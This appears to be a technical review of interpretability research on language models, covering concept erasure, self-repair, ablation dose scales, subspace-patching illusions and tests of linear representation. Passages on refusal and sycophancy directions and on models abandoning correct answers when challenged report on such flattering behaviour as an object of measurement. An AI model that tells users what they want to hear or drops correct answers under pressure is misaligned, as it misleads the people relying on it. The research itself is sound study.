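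Obliviator considers the covariance between the concept and f(h), where h is the activation and f is any function in a very large family of smooth functions. In the two-circle example, if the concept is coded as 0 or 1 and the classes are equally common, this covariance is zero for every linear f but 0.75 for the squared length of h. If the family is rich enough, the covariance is zero for all its functions only when the activation and the concept are statistically independent. Obliviator trains a series of small networks, each of which slightly reduces a combined measure of these covariances while keeping the output related to the original activation and, where labels exist, to a task.

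Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, use an ordinary projection instead. Their method, LEOPARD, searches for a subspace in which the whole distribution of activations, and not just its average, is the same for every value of the concept. The researcher chooses how many dimensions to keep. They compared it with two earlier methods, FaRM and KRaM, which train MLPs to erase the concept. The test used BERT's 768-dimensional activations for biographies:

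| Method | Gender accuracy | Occupation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| FaRM | 58.8% | 55.6% |
| KRaM | 56.4% | 51.4% |
| LEOPARD, 150 dimensions kept | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| LEOPARD, 50 dimensions kept | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| Guessing | 53.5% | 33.5% |

Hiding gender from a non-linear probe this way required discarding at least four-fifths of the dimensions and lowered occupation accuracy by 14.5 percentage points. On tweets labelled with the writer's race, inferred from dialect, LEOPARD did worse than FaRM and KRaM at both hiding race and preserving sentiment.

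Avitan and colleagues try to limit the damage to other information by keeping activations close to those that real text produces. Their method, MANCE, trains an MLP probe for the concept and finds the direction in which moving each activation would make the probe less certain. It keeps only the part of that direction along which similar activations naturally vary, takes a small step, and repeats this up to 60 times, regularly retraining the probe. The strongest version, which first applies LEACE and removes the two variance directions, lowered the gender probe's accuracy to within about 0.1 percentage points of 53.9% in all 13 models. Profession accuracy fell by only 1.4 points on average. When MANCE and Obliviator were each allowed to lower profession accuracy by up to five points, MANCE brought gender accuracy down to chance in 12 of the 13 models and Obliviator in none.

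These results are not comparable with LEOPARD's, although they look much better. Avitan and colleagues trained on 7,200 biographies, while LEOPARD's training set has about 260,000, and a probe with more data may find weaker traces of gender. A probe that always predicts the more common gender also scores that gender's share of the data, and the Gemma result suggests that this can happen while information remains. Avitan and colleagues also used scores on the test data to choose the best step for each model.

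MANCE takes more computation than LEACE. In one timing test it took about eight minutes, compared with under four seconds for LEACE, and it has to look up similar activations for every new input. Obliviator's output can have a different number of dimensions from the original activation, in which case a researcher can't put it back into the model to see how the model's behaviour changes.

No erasure method guarantees that a concept is hidden from every possible probe. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that such a guarantee is impossible in practice without destroying other information, unless one knows in detail how the data were generated. In the worst case, an activation could contain the concept in encrypted form, and no practical probe would detect it.

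### Correlated concepts

Information about a concept can also remain because other features correlate with it. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (Guerner, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that uses "walk" only in the plural and "go" only in the singular. Even if an eraser removes exactly the direction for grammatical number, the choice of verb still reveals the number every time. Removing that information too would mean erasing which verb the model is about to use.

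Guerner and colleagues therefore break the correlation by combining the number component of one activation with the rest of another, then measure what remains. By this measure, a single LEACE direction contained much of the information about grammatical number in English, and removing it left other information relatively intact. Changing the component along this direction also controlled whether the model produced a singular or plural verb. Linear erasure works well in this case, though an ordinary probe might have suggested otherwise. The same control did not work for grammatical gender in French.

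Correlation can also make linear guardedness itself leave information behind. Suppose a dataset contains only nurses and surgeons, and that 80% of the women and 20% of the men are nurses. A coordinate that is 1 for nurses and 0 for surgeons averages 0.8 for women and 0.2 for men, so an eraser for gender has to change it. Subtracting 0.6 for every woman gives both groups an average of 0.2:

| | Nurses | Surgeons |
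|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.4 | −0.6 |
| Men | 1 | 0 |

Gender is now linearly guarded, but anyone who knows a person's profession can still read their gender from this coordinate. He and colleagues prove that if profession and gender are associated, an eraser cannot make the genders' averages equal both overall and within each profession unless it also removes the difference between the professions' averages. A later layer might use the remaining gender information if attention brings in the profession from another token.

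Such leakage appeared in all four image models that the study tested with LEACE, on 85 pairs of facial attributes. The study also tested chest X-rays, where a chest tube is strongly associated with the diagnosis. After LEACE, the tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis, even though an attack that used only the activations predicted the tube less well than the diagnosis alone did.

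Belrose and colleagues found a related effect in the biographies. Among people in the same profession, they compared how often a classifier correctly identified that profession for women and for men. Erasing gender from BERT's activations reduced the gap between the two rates from 0.198 to 0.084. When they retrained the classifier on the erased activations, the gap rose to 0.158, even though the classifier was linear.

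### Features that share a direction

Removing one concept completely can weaken another, even when everything is linear. Suppose a network stores feature A along the unit vector u and feature B along the unit vector v, with cosine similarity ρ. Projecting out v shortens A's vector to √(1 − ρ²) times its original length, or 0.44 times when ρ = 0.9.

A linear edit that isn't an ordinary projection can remove B and keep A intact, but Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, proved that it must then stretch some activations by a factor of at least

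1/√(1 − ρ²)

Only the part of u perpendicular to v can survive the removal of B. That part has length √(1 − ρ²), so the edit has to multiply it by 1/√(1 − ρ²) to restore it to length 1, which amplifies any noise in the same direction equally. This factor is 2.3 at ρ = 0.9 and 7.1 at ρ = 0.99. If the directions are identical or opposite, no linear edit can remove one feature and keep the other.

Samanta and colleagues tested the extreme case in small autoencoders that compress 16 features into four dimensions, with A and B in opposite directions. LEACE reduced the AUROC for detecting B from 0.853 to 0.502, but raised the squared error on A from 0.020 to 0.044. Always outputting zero for A would give an error of 0.041, so the edit also destroyed A. In *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, Pont and Garth (2026) found less of this damage when they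 first separated the unwanted concept from the information needed for a task. This separation raised accuracy on the group with the lowest accuracy by an average of 21.89 percentage points, with similar leakage.

A network can stop reporting B without harming A by changing only how it reads the activation. When Samanta and colleagues trained just the output stage to stop reporting B, A's error stayed at 0.020 and B's output fell to near chance, with an AUROC of 0.505 across 100 models. Restoring a single offset in the output stage raised the AUROC to 0.815. The loss of B from the output is therefore weak evidence that the network has lost the information. When they let the rest of the network train at the same rate, restoring the offset no longer recovered B. A linear probe found almost nothing, though more flexible probes still detected traces of B.

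### Self-repair

Even a clean removal may have only a small effect on behaviour, because later components compensate for it. In a phenomenon called self-repair, ablating one component of a language model often causes others to shift their outputs in ways that partly restore the original answer.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) reviews earlier examples of self-repair, in which other parts of a model compensate for an ablated one. In GPT-2 Small, ablating the attention heads that copy a name to the output makes "backup" heads contribute more and weakens heads that had opposed the name. Another study found a head that suppresses whatever token the model is about to predict, so ablating the source of that prediction also lifts the suppression. Rushing and Nanda attributed self-repair partly to normalisation, which enlarges the remaining signals when one disappears,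 and partly to neurons in late layers. They concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism.

Most of these studies compared the intact model with one ablated version. Two measurements aren't enough to tell whether a backup component switches on when the signal disappears or responds in proportion to the signal all the time. Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the strength of the signal. The response of a component that switches on would stay flat until the signal fell below some level and then rise, while a proportional response would follow a straight line.

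### Ablations as doses

Ahmad and colleagues asked four instruction-tuned models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, to judge whether statements were true or false. The statements came in pairs that differed in only one fact, which made one true and the other false. In each model, one or two neurons, called core neurons, accounted for 53–57% of the gap between the scores for "true" and "false".

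Let a be a core neuron's activation on one statement and a′ its activation on the partner statement. Setting the neuron to a value v gives a dose of

λ = 2(m − v)/(a′ − a), where m = (a + a′)/2

A dose of 1 is the neuron's normal value, and −1 is its value on the partner statement. At 0, the midpoint, the neuron no longer distinguishes the two statements. Every standard ablation sets the neuron to a point on this scale. The table gives two invented pairs. In pair A the neuron is at 3 on the true statement and −1 on the false one, and in pair B it is at 3 and 1. Mean ablation sets it to 1.5, the average of these four values. Assuming a linear response, the last two columns compare the effect on the true statement with the effect of moving the neuron to the midpoint.

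| Ablation | Dose, pair A | Dose, pair B | Relative effect, A | Relative effect, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set to zero | −0.5 | −2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Set to the mean | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| Swap with partner | −1 | −1 | 2 | 2 |

The same ablation can therefore affect pairs differently. Setting the neuron to the mean removes part of the signal in pair A but partly reverses it in pair B. Zeroing is the most misleading here because in pair B it pushes the neuron past its value on the false statement, so later layers receive a stronger signal for "false" than any statement in the pair produces. The same happens when the neuron is zeroed on the false statement, whose dose rises to 2. Projection ablation carries this risk because it also sets a component to zero. LEACE avoids it by moving the component to its overall average.

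Ahmad and colleagues then measured how 81 later units, mostly neurons, contributed to the verdict at different doses. They fitted

contribution = own + γλ

where "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the core neurons. A unit with a negative γ is a counterweight, which opposes the core's signal, and a unit with a positive γ is a relay, which passes it on. The slope was reliably different from zero in 68 of the 81 units, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at 0.5 and −0.5 with a median error of 9% of each unit's range, and an R² of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model.

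This gives a simple account of self-repair. Suppose the core adds 4λ to the verdict directly and a counterweight adds −1.5λ. In the intact model, where λ = 1, they add 2.5 in total. Moving the core to a dose of 0 removes both terms, so the verdict falls by 2.5 instead of 4. The difference of 1.5 arises because the counterweight's negative contribution disappears along with the core's signal, although it can look as if the counterweight compensated for the ablation. The ablation score of 2.5 is correct for the total effect of the core's signal, but reading it as the direct contribution would underestimate that contribution by more than a third.

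The account fits these units well but may not explain all self-repair. Ahmad and colleagues chose the units by whether their output weights favoured or suppressed words related to truth, so the large share of counterweights may not be typical. Their main experiment covered one task at one token position. In a further test on GPT-2 Small's name-copying task, seven of the ten heads the intervention could reach followed the line, all as counterweights. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response they audited in the main task.

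The results also support linear response, since the later units responded almost in proportion to the dose over the range of values that real statements produce. The study of moral foundations likewise found nearly linear responses to small steering doses. Beyond a dose of −1 the response levelled off, so a line fitted within the natural range would overestimate the effect of a stronger intervention, including zero ablation on a pair like B. Ahmad and colleagues accept that another smooth curve might fit as well, because the test doses of 0.5 and −0.5 lie between the fitted ones.

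Additivity held less well than proportionality. In models with two core neurons, changing both at a low dose moved the later units more than the sum of the effects of changing each alone. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that when they changed only one core neuron, the other still carried part of the signal. Ablating the neurons one at a time and adding the effects would therefore underestimate how much the later units depend on the pair.

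## Does a successful intervention show that the model uses that direction?

A probe's accuracy doesn't show that a model relies on a direction, so researchers often also steer along the direction or project it out. They take a change in behaviour as evidence that the model uses the direction. This is better evidence than accuracy alone, but it can still mislead. Some directions steer a model well, but removing them makes no difference. Others pass both tests even though the model doesn't use them in an ordinary run.

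### Detecting, steering and removing

Suppose a unit vector v stands for a concept, h is an activation, and g is the gradient of an output score with respect to h. For small changes,

effect of adding αv ≈ α(g·v)

effect of projecting out v ≈ −(h·v)(g·v)

Steering can work along a direction v that contributes almost nothing in ordinary use, because the researcher chooses the steering strength α but not the natural component h·v. Steering only requires g·v to be non-zero, which depends on how later layers respond. Detection only requires h·v to differ between inputs with and without the concept, which depends on what earlier layers wrote. The effect of removing the direction depends on both h·v and g·v. If g·v = 0.1, steering with α = 20 raises the score by 2, but projecting out a natural component of 3 lowers it by only 0.3.

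A probe and the model's output can also rely on different parts of an activation. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) compared the SAE latents behind a truth probe with those that most influenced the model's answer of "True" or "False". Removing latents in both groups flipped the answer for 13–27% of statements, depending on how many were removed. Removing an equal number from the probe's group alone flipped 6%, and removing random latents flipped 1%. In Llama 3.2 1B, *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) found that removing features that fed only the probe never changed the model's most likely next token, for any of four concepts. Removing features that fed only the output always changed it, which is less surprising because the method had selected them for their influence on the output.

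In 2026, an independent researcher applied all three tests to directions for refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in four model families. The directions came from either a difference of means or logistic regression. The write-up reports that all of them detected the behaviour with an AUROC of at least 0.91 and steered it, although its table gives one direction an AUROC of 0.49. In Llama 3, both sycophancy directions passed the detection and steering tests. Projecting out the difference-of-means direction reduced sycophancy, but projecting out the logistic regression direction had no clear effect. Of the eight directions in the table, four passed the removal test, three failed, and one failed at three of four checkpoints. A direction passed only if the 95% interval for the change in behaviour was entirely on the expected side of zero, so some directions that failed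 may still have small effects.

The author attributes the failure to a correlated confound rather than non-linearity. If sycophantic examples also tend to be more formal, for example, the difference of means mixes sycophancy with formality, and projecting it out may remove mostly formality. In one model, the author removed the direction of greatest variation within each class, then recomputed the difference of means. Projecting out the new direction reduced the behaviour by 17 percentage points, after projecting out the original one had failed.

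This explanation fits the sycophancy case less well. The difference of means worked there, and the same check found no confound in it. The direction that failed was a set of probe weights. A likely reason, which also motivates LEACE, is that a probe gives more weight to coordinates with little noise, so the concept can survive in the others.

### Why a confound can look like non-linearity

Two invented models with two-dimensional activations (x, y) show how hard it is to distinguish these causes from a model's behavior alone. In the first, x represents sycophancy and y represents formality. In the examples used to find the direction, sycophantic activations average (3, 4) and the others average (−3, −4), so the normalized difference of means is v = (0.6, 0.8). The table shows results for a new prompt in a neutral style, where y = 0. In the second model, sycophantic activations are (1, 3)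 or (1, −3) equally often and the others are (−1, 0), so the difference of means points along x.

| | Confound | Non-linear encoding |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic activation | (3, 0) | (1, 3) or (1, −3) |
| The model is sycophantic when | x is above 0 | x plus the absolute value of y is above 2 |
| Component along v | 1.8 | 1 |
| After steering against v | (−0.6, −4.8), behaviour stops | (−2, 3) or (−2, −3), behaviour stops |
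| After projecting out v | (1.92, −1.44), behaviour continues | (0, 3) or (0, −3), behaviour continues |

The steering doses are 6 and 3. Both directions can be used to detect and steer sycophancy, but removing either one does not stop it. After the projection, a new linear probe trained on neutral prompts would still detect sycophancy in the first model but not in the second, because both classes in the second model then average (0, 0).

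Removal can also fail because later components compensate for it, or because the network stores the concept twice. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives the example h = (y, y), where a probe happens to use the first coordinate. Projecting out the probe's direction changes nothing if the model reads the second coordinate, but performance collapses if it reads the first, even though the activation still contains y.

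Jiang tested this in small sequence models on tasks such as tracking how deeply brackets are nested. After one direction was removed, a newly trained probe recovered the original accuracy in every case checked. But removing every direction found by iterative nullspace projection lowered relative accuracy by 0.71 and 0.89 in two pretrained models, while removing random subspaces of the same size lowered it by less than 0.03. So if removing a single direction doesn't change a model's behavior, that is weak evidence that the model doesn't use the concept.

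### An illusion in a linear network

A direction can also pass the removal test when the network doesn't use it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, studied subspace patching, which replaces only an activation's component along v with its value from another input:

patched h = h + (h′·v − h·v)v

Their toy network turns a number x into the hidden state (x, 0, x), then sums the three units with weights 0, 2 and 1, so its output is 0·x + 2·0 + 1·x = x. Only the third unit carries the signal to the output. The first varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The second would affect the output but is always zero, so they call it dormant.

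Now patch from an input x′ into x along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines the disconnected unit with the dormant one. The hidden state becomes

((x + x′)/2, (x′ − x)/2, x)

and the output is 2·(x′ − x)/2 + x = x′. With x = 1 and x′ = 5, the state is (3, 2, 1) and the output is 5. This is the full effect that patching the third unit would have, but the third unit hasn't changed. The disconnected unit supplies the difference between the inputs, and the patch transfers that difference to the dormant unit, which changes the output.

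This direction passes all three tests. Its component is x/√2, so it detects the input perfectly. Adding αv raises the output by √2·α. Projecting it out leaves (x/2, −x/2, x), whose output is −x + x = 0, so removal appears to show that the network depends on the direction. But removal, like addition, changes the output only through the dormant unit, which it sets to −x/2, cancelling the real signal.

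The network is linear throughout, with no activation function, softmax or normalisation, and both linear encoding and linear response hold exactly. Checking the response at many edit strengths would give a perfect straight line, so it would not reveal the problem. The error is the inference from "this edit changes the output" to "the network normally uses this direction".

Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that their toy example depends on treating the three units as meaningful. Rotating the hidden layer's coordinates gives an equivalent network in which the illusory direction is the unit that carries the signal. They argue that this objection is weaker for a transformer, where a similar rotation would have to mix the activations of separate components, such as an MLP layer and the residual stream.

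### The same pattern in GPT-2 Small

They found a similar direction in GPT-2 Small on indirect object identification, the two-name task. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching it produces the outputs a proposed algorithm predicts. The direction was meant to encode the order in which the names first appear. The table shows how much each patch reduced the logit difference between the correct name and the other name. A value above 100% means the wrong name had the higher logit on average after the patch.

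| Location | Learned direction | Same direction without its disconnected part | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| An MLP layer | 46.7% | 13.5% | −8% |
| Residual stream | 140.7% | 127.5% | 123.6% |

In the MLP layer, one direction appears to account for almost half of the model's preference, yet patching the whole layer slightly strengthens that preference. The layer has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activation space can't affect the output. Much of the learned direction lies in those dimensions, and removing that part eliminates most of the effect. A direction with an even stronger effect exists when the layer's weights are replaced with random ones, which suggests that training did not create a special pathway there.

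The residual-stream direction, by contrast, keeps most of its effect when Makelov and colleagues remove the part that the relevant attention heads don't read. It also has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction to which those heads are most sensitive. They therefore recommend searching in the residual stream, which all earlier information at a token has to pass through, and checking a direction with evidence beyond its effect on the output.

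Makelov, Lange and Nanda expect the illusion to be common in MLP layers that lie between two components communicating through the residual stream. Such a layer will usually contain one direction that correlates with the communicated concept but doesn't affect the output, and another that could change the output. A search can combine the two into a direction that changes the output when patched, even though the model doesn't normally use it. In GPT-2 XL, they also found directions that changed a recalled fact, such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands, although patching the whole MLP activation had a negligible effect.

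### Is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the label "illusion". They see these directions as facts about how networks represent information, and argue that the proposed test can reject good explanations. In the toy model, the third unit carries the signal, but the test removes the part of its direction, (0, 0, 1), that can't affect the output. They calculate that patching the remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2), keeps only 20% of the effect.

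That figure depends on leaving the remainder at its reduced length. If the remainder is rescaled to length 1, as subspace patching normally requires, it keeps 100%. But the illusory direction also keeps 100% after rescaling, because the toy has only one output and both remainders point along (0, 2, 1). The test therefore can't distinguish the two directions in the toy, which supports the objection but not the figure it gives. The test is more informative for the MLP layer, which writes to 768 dimensions.

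Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from GPT-2. Patching the MLP direction changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find any structure. A large percentage reduction in logit difference may not change behaviour. For example, if the probability of the correct name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference falls by about 50%, but the prediction stays the same. Makelov and colleagues reply in effect that several components often share a task, so three with a similar effect could together reverse the prediction. For factual recall, Wu and colleagues object that training a direction on one pair of facts risks overfitting.

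The MLP layer might also contain two real signals that normally cancel. Patching one direction would then expose a signal, while patching the whole layer would not. Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely, partly because the effect appears with random weights. Either way, the −8% result makes it hard to argue that the layer as a whole transmits the order of the names.

A version of this problem can occur without a dormant unit. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical language model with an extra neuron that records the gender of a sentence's subject but connects to nothing, and a separate number direction that determines whether the verb is singular or plural. Suppose the gender neuron is −3 for "man" and 3 for "woman", and the number coordinate is −1 for both. Patching from "woman" into "man" along the diagonal between these coordinates adds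 3 to each, which raises number from −1 to 2. The verb changes from "is" to "are", as if the model made verbs agree with gender. The number direction is active in ordinary use, so checking for dormant directions would not expose the false link. Using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations, the study found such links in trained models on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition tasks.

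### How training objectives inflate effects

The usual training objective for DAS rewards larger effects, so it tends to find directions that exaggerate what the network does. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, compare learned directions with patching the whole activation at the same place, which requires no training. If Δ is the difference between the two inputs' activations, patching along a unit vector d has a first-order effect of

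(g·d)(Δ·d)

The effects of patching each direction in a full set of perpendicular directions add up to g·Δ, the effect of patching the whole activation. Patching a single direction can have a larger effect than this total only if the effects of the other directions add up to a negative number.

In their two-dimensional example, Δ = (1, 0) and g = (1, 1), so patching the whole activation has an effect of 1. Patching only along the direction halfway between Δ and g has an effect of 1.21, and patching along the perpendicular direction has an effect of −0.21. If g is instead (0, 1), patching the whole activation has no effect, but patching along the halfway direction still has an effect of 0.5. As in the illusion, this direction combines the first coordinate, which the input changes but the output doesn't use, with the second, which the output uses but the input doesn't change.

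In the three-unit toy example, the illusory direction has exactly the same effect as the whole patch, so comparing effect sizes would not show that it is illusory. The most effective direction possible would have 2.08 times that effect, so a search for larger effects would select it over the third unit, which actually carries the signal.

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested fourteen language models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. At the last activation before the output, patching the whole activation has exactly the same effect as replacing the entire input. DAS with its usual cross-entropy loss significantly exceeded that effect in 1,103 of 1,168 cases, and each model's median effect was 1.64 to 3.00 times as large. Training from the same starting directions with a loss that targeted the true effect gave results that differed from it by a median of 3%. Since only the loss had changed, most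 of the excess came from the training objective.

The excess also appeared in the middle of the network. In six smaller models, DAS had a significantly larger effect than the whole activation at 16,489 of 18,221 sites. In another comparison, which also allowed for patching a second region of the same layer, DAS had an effect at 4,300 sites where the network's own activations had no significant positive effect. Most of those effects were small. Holding attention weights fixed removed 58% of the total excess over the whole activation, because a learned direction can raise attention to a token that the model would otherwise largely ignore. The non-linearity of softmax contributes here, although the toy example shows that the problem can occur without it.

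An inflated effect doesn't prove that a direction is wrong. The residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues validated also had a larger effect than the whole activation (140.7% compared with 123.6%). But the size of the effect isn't evidence that a learned direction isolates a concept better. Difference-of-means directions, which aren't trained on the output, mostly had effects close to those of the whole activation. The experiments used patching, so these figures may not carry over to steering or projection ablation.

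### Does dropping linearity help?

If some concepts lie on curves, a linear search may miss variables that a network uses. A more flexible search could find them, but might also identify variables that the network doesn't use. Researchers usually use DAS within causal abstraction, a framework that compares a network with a proposed algorithm. They swap an internal variable of the algorithm between two inputs, swap the matching part of the network's activation, and check whether the outputs agree. An alignment map φ defines the matching part by converting the activation to new coordinates, and φ⁻¹ converts it back after the swap. The framework allows any invertible map, but DAS uses only rotations.

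Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without this restriction, any algorithm for a task can be matched to any network that solves it, under fairly mild assumptions. The most important are that different inputs produce different activations, and that every layer has some activation that leads to each possible output. Roughly, φ can then identify the input from the activation, compute the algorithm's variable and store it in a coordinate. After the swap, φ⁻¹ can map the result to an activation that produces the output the algorithm requires. Because the map itself can compute the algorithm, a perfect match reveals little about the network.

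They tested this on indirect object identification with Pythia models of 31 to 410 million parameters. Only the two largest models had learned the task. Yet with a sufficiently flexible non-linear map, randomly initialised models of every size matched the chosen algorithm on 100% of test examples. The theorem doesn't cover this result, because it assumes that the network solves the task. In the largest model, an eight-layer map matched the algorithm almost perfectly throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task at around step 3,000. With a linear map, the match improved roughly as the model's own performance did.

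A perfect match found with an unrestricted map is therefore no evidence that a network implements an algorithm. Probes with too much capacity have the same problem, and testing the match by intervention doesn't solve it.

The better agreement between linear maps and training doesn't prove that networks store their variables linearly. Sutter and colleagues find it suggestive, but they say they can't formally justify that intuition. A linear map also sometimes matched the algorithm more often than the model solved the task, so the map itself may learn part of the task. A linear map is also enough for the false link between gender and verb number.

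Non-linear maps can still be useful despite this result. The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but not that a researcher can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. When the training and test sentences used different names, the learned non-linear map matched the algorithm poorly. A map that transferred to new names would be better evidence than one that only fitted familiar ones, though transfer alone would not rule out a false link.

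Trying linear maps first still makes practical sense. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reported no known case of a pretrained large language model storing a causal variable non-linearly (storing it linearly in several dimensions does not count). But most searches have used linear maps, which could have missed non-linear cases.

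## How can linearity be tested in a particular case?

A researcher can test each assumption behind a linear method on the concept and model being studied. Most of the tests take little compute, but a good score can have causes other than linearity, so each test needs a control to estimate what the score would be if the assumption were false.

### A claim that a test can refute

A test needs a claim precise enough to fail, which is why Lee and colleagues want every claim about linearity to name its model, layer, feature and dataset. Naming the feature means giving a rule that labels every input, a loss that scores predictions of the label, and a tolerance ε. The feature is linearly represented if there are weights W and an offset b for which

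average loss of Wh + b over the dataset ≤ ε

For example, someone might claim that at layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B, a linear probe can tell positive from negative English film reviews with an error rate of at most 10%. If the best probe has an error rate of 15%, the claim is false. Its defender can try another layer, but that would test a new claim. "Dataset" here means the kind of text, not a particular training sample, so the probe must stay within the 10% limit on new reviews.

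A claim that the model uses the feature must also name an intervention and the change in output that should follow.

A linearity claim is easy to write down, but one that passes the test may still mean little. The researcher chooses what error rate to allow, and if it is 50%, every balanced yes-or-no label passes. An untrained network can also pass, and so can seven separate probes for the days of the week, even if the network represents the days on a circle.

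### Linear encoding

The usual test trains a linear probe and a small MLP probe on the same activations and compares them on held-out examples. Agarwal (2026), in *POOLBENCH*, applied it to 17 concepts, such as toxicity and academic tone, in Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B. The probes read the average activation over a passage, and the measure is

gap = AUROC of the MLP probe − AUROC of the linear probe

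Agarwal flags a concept as non-linear if the gap is at least 0.03, a threshold set before the main experiments. Agarwal flagged six concepts in Llama and Gemma and five in Mistral, where the sentiment of film reviews fell just below the threshold with a gap of 0.027. The margin of error for a single test fold is about 0.028, so a gap just above the threshold is not meaningfully different from one just below it.

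| Linear probe | MLP probe | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| High | About the same | A weighted sum can recover the label on this kind of data |
| Low | High | The label needs a non-linear readout at this layer, or the MLP computed it |
| Near 0.5 | Near 0.5 | No conclusion about linearity |
| High | Lower | The MLP probably overfitted |

The gap between non-linear and linear probe scores can't reveal non-linear structure when the linear probe is already near the maximum score. For academic tone in Llama, the linear probe scored 0.9998, so the largest possible gap was 0.0002.

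Both probes can score low because of how the researcher combines tokens. On concepts of medium difficulty, averaging the activations within each of four segments of a passage and then averaging the results scored 0.042 to 0.113 higher than using the last token alone. This gain exceeds the threshold for calling a concept non-linear.

Agarwal's results for the hardest concepts, which include hedging and causation, need a different explanation. Agarwal describes the scores as near chance and concludes that the models barely represent these concepts at the chosen layer. But several average scores were about 0.39 to 0.41, and a probe that finds nothing should score about 0.5. The likely cause is the data, which pair each passage with a near-copy that lacks the marker words. If a pair is split between training and test data, the probe learns that the original is positive and then gives its near-copy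 a high score too, although the copy's label is negative. This would push the AUROC below 0.5 even if the layer represents the concept well. Keeping both members of a pair in the same fold prevents the error. (Agarwal also lists legal formality and density of negation both as flagged concepts and as concepts with a negative gap, which can't both be right.)

Related examples can also inflate a score. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) looked for a direction that predicts when a model will give up a correct answer. Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 1B answered trivia questions, received an objection such as "Are you sure?", and answered again. In a pilot with 52 episodes from 13 questions, a difference-of-means direction separated the episodes where Qwen gave up its answer from those where it kept it, with an AUROC of 0.81. That score came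 from the same episodes used to find the direction, a weakness Braun's classifier shares. When Aamir and Bin Adil held out whole questions, the AUROC fell to 0.53.

As a control, Aamir and Bin Adil shuffled the labels within each question 20 times, reran the whole procedure each time, and set a threshold two standard deviations above the average shuffled result. With all the data, Qwen's best layer scored 0.582 against a threshold of 0.574, and Llama's scored 0.548 against 0.581. Both scores were far below the 0.70 they had decided in advance to require. Qwen only narrowly passed its threshold, and its score came from the best of 28 layers, so the result is weak evidence of even a faint signal.

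A test can fail because the procedure could not have found anything. Here, the same procedure perfectly separated prompts with an objection from prompts without one, which rules out a broken pipeline. But those prompts also differ in length and format, which makes them easy to separate. A control with a signal about as faint as the expected one would be more informative. Aamir and Bin Adil rightly conclude only that they found no single usable direction at this position, in these models, with this much data. A non-linear probe or a different location might still succeed.

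Probing takes little compute once the activations are available. Agarwal's 969 combinations of concept, model and pooling rule took about four hours on a high-end GPU, or 15 seconds each.

### Statistical tests

Some researchers test linearity with a formal hypothesis test. In *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*, Reizinger and colleagues (2024) proved that, under certain assumptions about how the data arise, training a classifier recovers the hidden variables behind the data up to a linear map. To check this on real photographs, they trained linear classifiers on the second-to-last layer of two image models to predict human-annotated attributes, such as whether an image is unusually dark. They then used a t-test to compare each classifier's accuracy with the 50% expected from guessing, dividing the significance level of 0.05 by 85 to account for the number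 of tests.

Most attributes passed the test, but the classifiers could also predict brightness and darkness from untrained networks or from the raw pixels. For those two attributes, passing the test is not evidence of what training did.

These tests are also easy to pass. An accuracy of 52% is statistically significant if the measurements are precise enough, but a probe that is wrong 48% of the time is weak evidence that a network stores an attribute along a direction. The ten accuracies behind each test come from resampling the same images, so they vary less than accuracies from ten new sets of images would, which makes a significant result more likely.

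Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings*, tested something closer to additive decomposition: whether the vector for a sentence is a sum of vectors for the concepts in it. They used 2,458 sentences labelled with 47 concepts, such as "location" and "genre", in 90 combinations. They first checked that weighted sums of the labels correlate with weighted sums of the vectors' coordinates. Then they left out one combination at a time, estimated a vector for each concept from the others, and predicted the missing combination by addition:

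predicted vector for {location, genre} = vector for location + vector for genre

To obtain a baseline, they repeated this 100 times with the sentences and labels paired at random.

| Model | Cosine similarity, real | Cosine similarity, shuffled | In nearest five, real | In nearest five, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBERT | 0.776 | 0.487 | 59% | 4% |
| GPT embeddings | 0.775 | 0.494 | 57% | 4% |
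| Llama 2 7B | 0.936 | 0.815 | 52% | 5% |

The last two columns give the share of cases in which the true vector was among the five closest to the prediction. Addition clearly works better than chance, but it misses in more than 40% of cases. The misses could come from non-linear structure, from concepts missing from the list, or from labels that overlap, as when the name of a theatre reveals its location.

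Cosine similarity is misleading without a shuffled baseline. An untrained version of BERT scored 0.9884, higher than any trained model in the study, but its shuffled score was 0.9882. All its vectors point in nearly the same direction, so any prediction scores high. Guo and colleagues conclude that the untrained vectors don't capture relations between concepts. But the right vector was among the nearest five 44% of the time, the same as after a million training steps, compared with about 6% for guessing among 90 combinations. So some additive structure seems to exist before training, probably because sentences about the same concepts share words. A shuffled baseline can't separate that structure from what the network learned, so the test also needs an untrained network for comparison.

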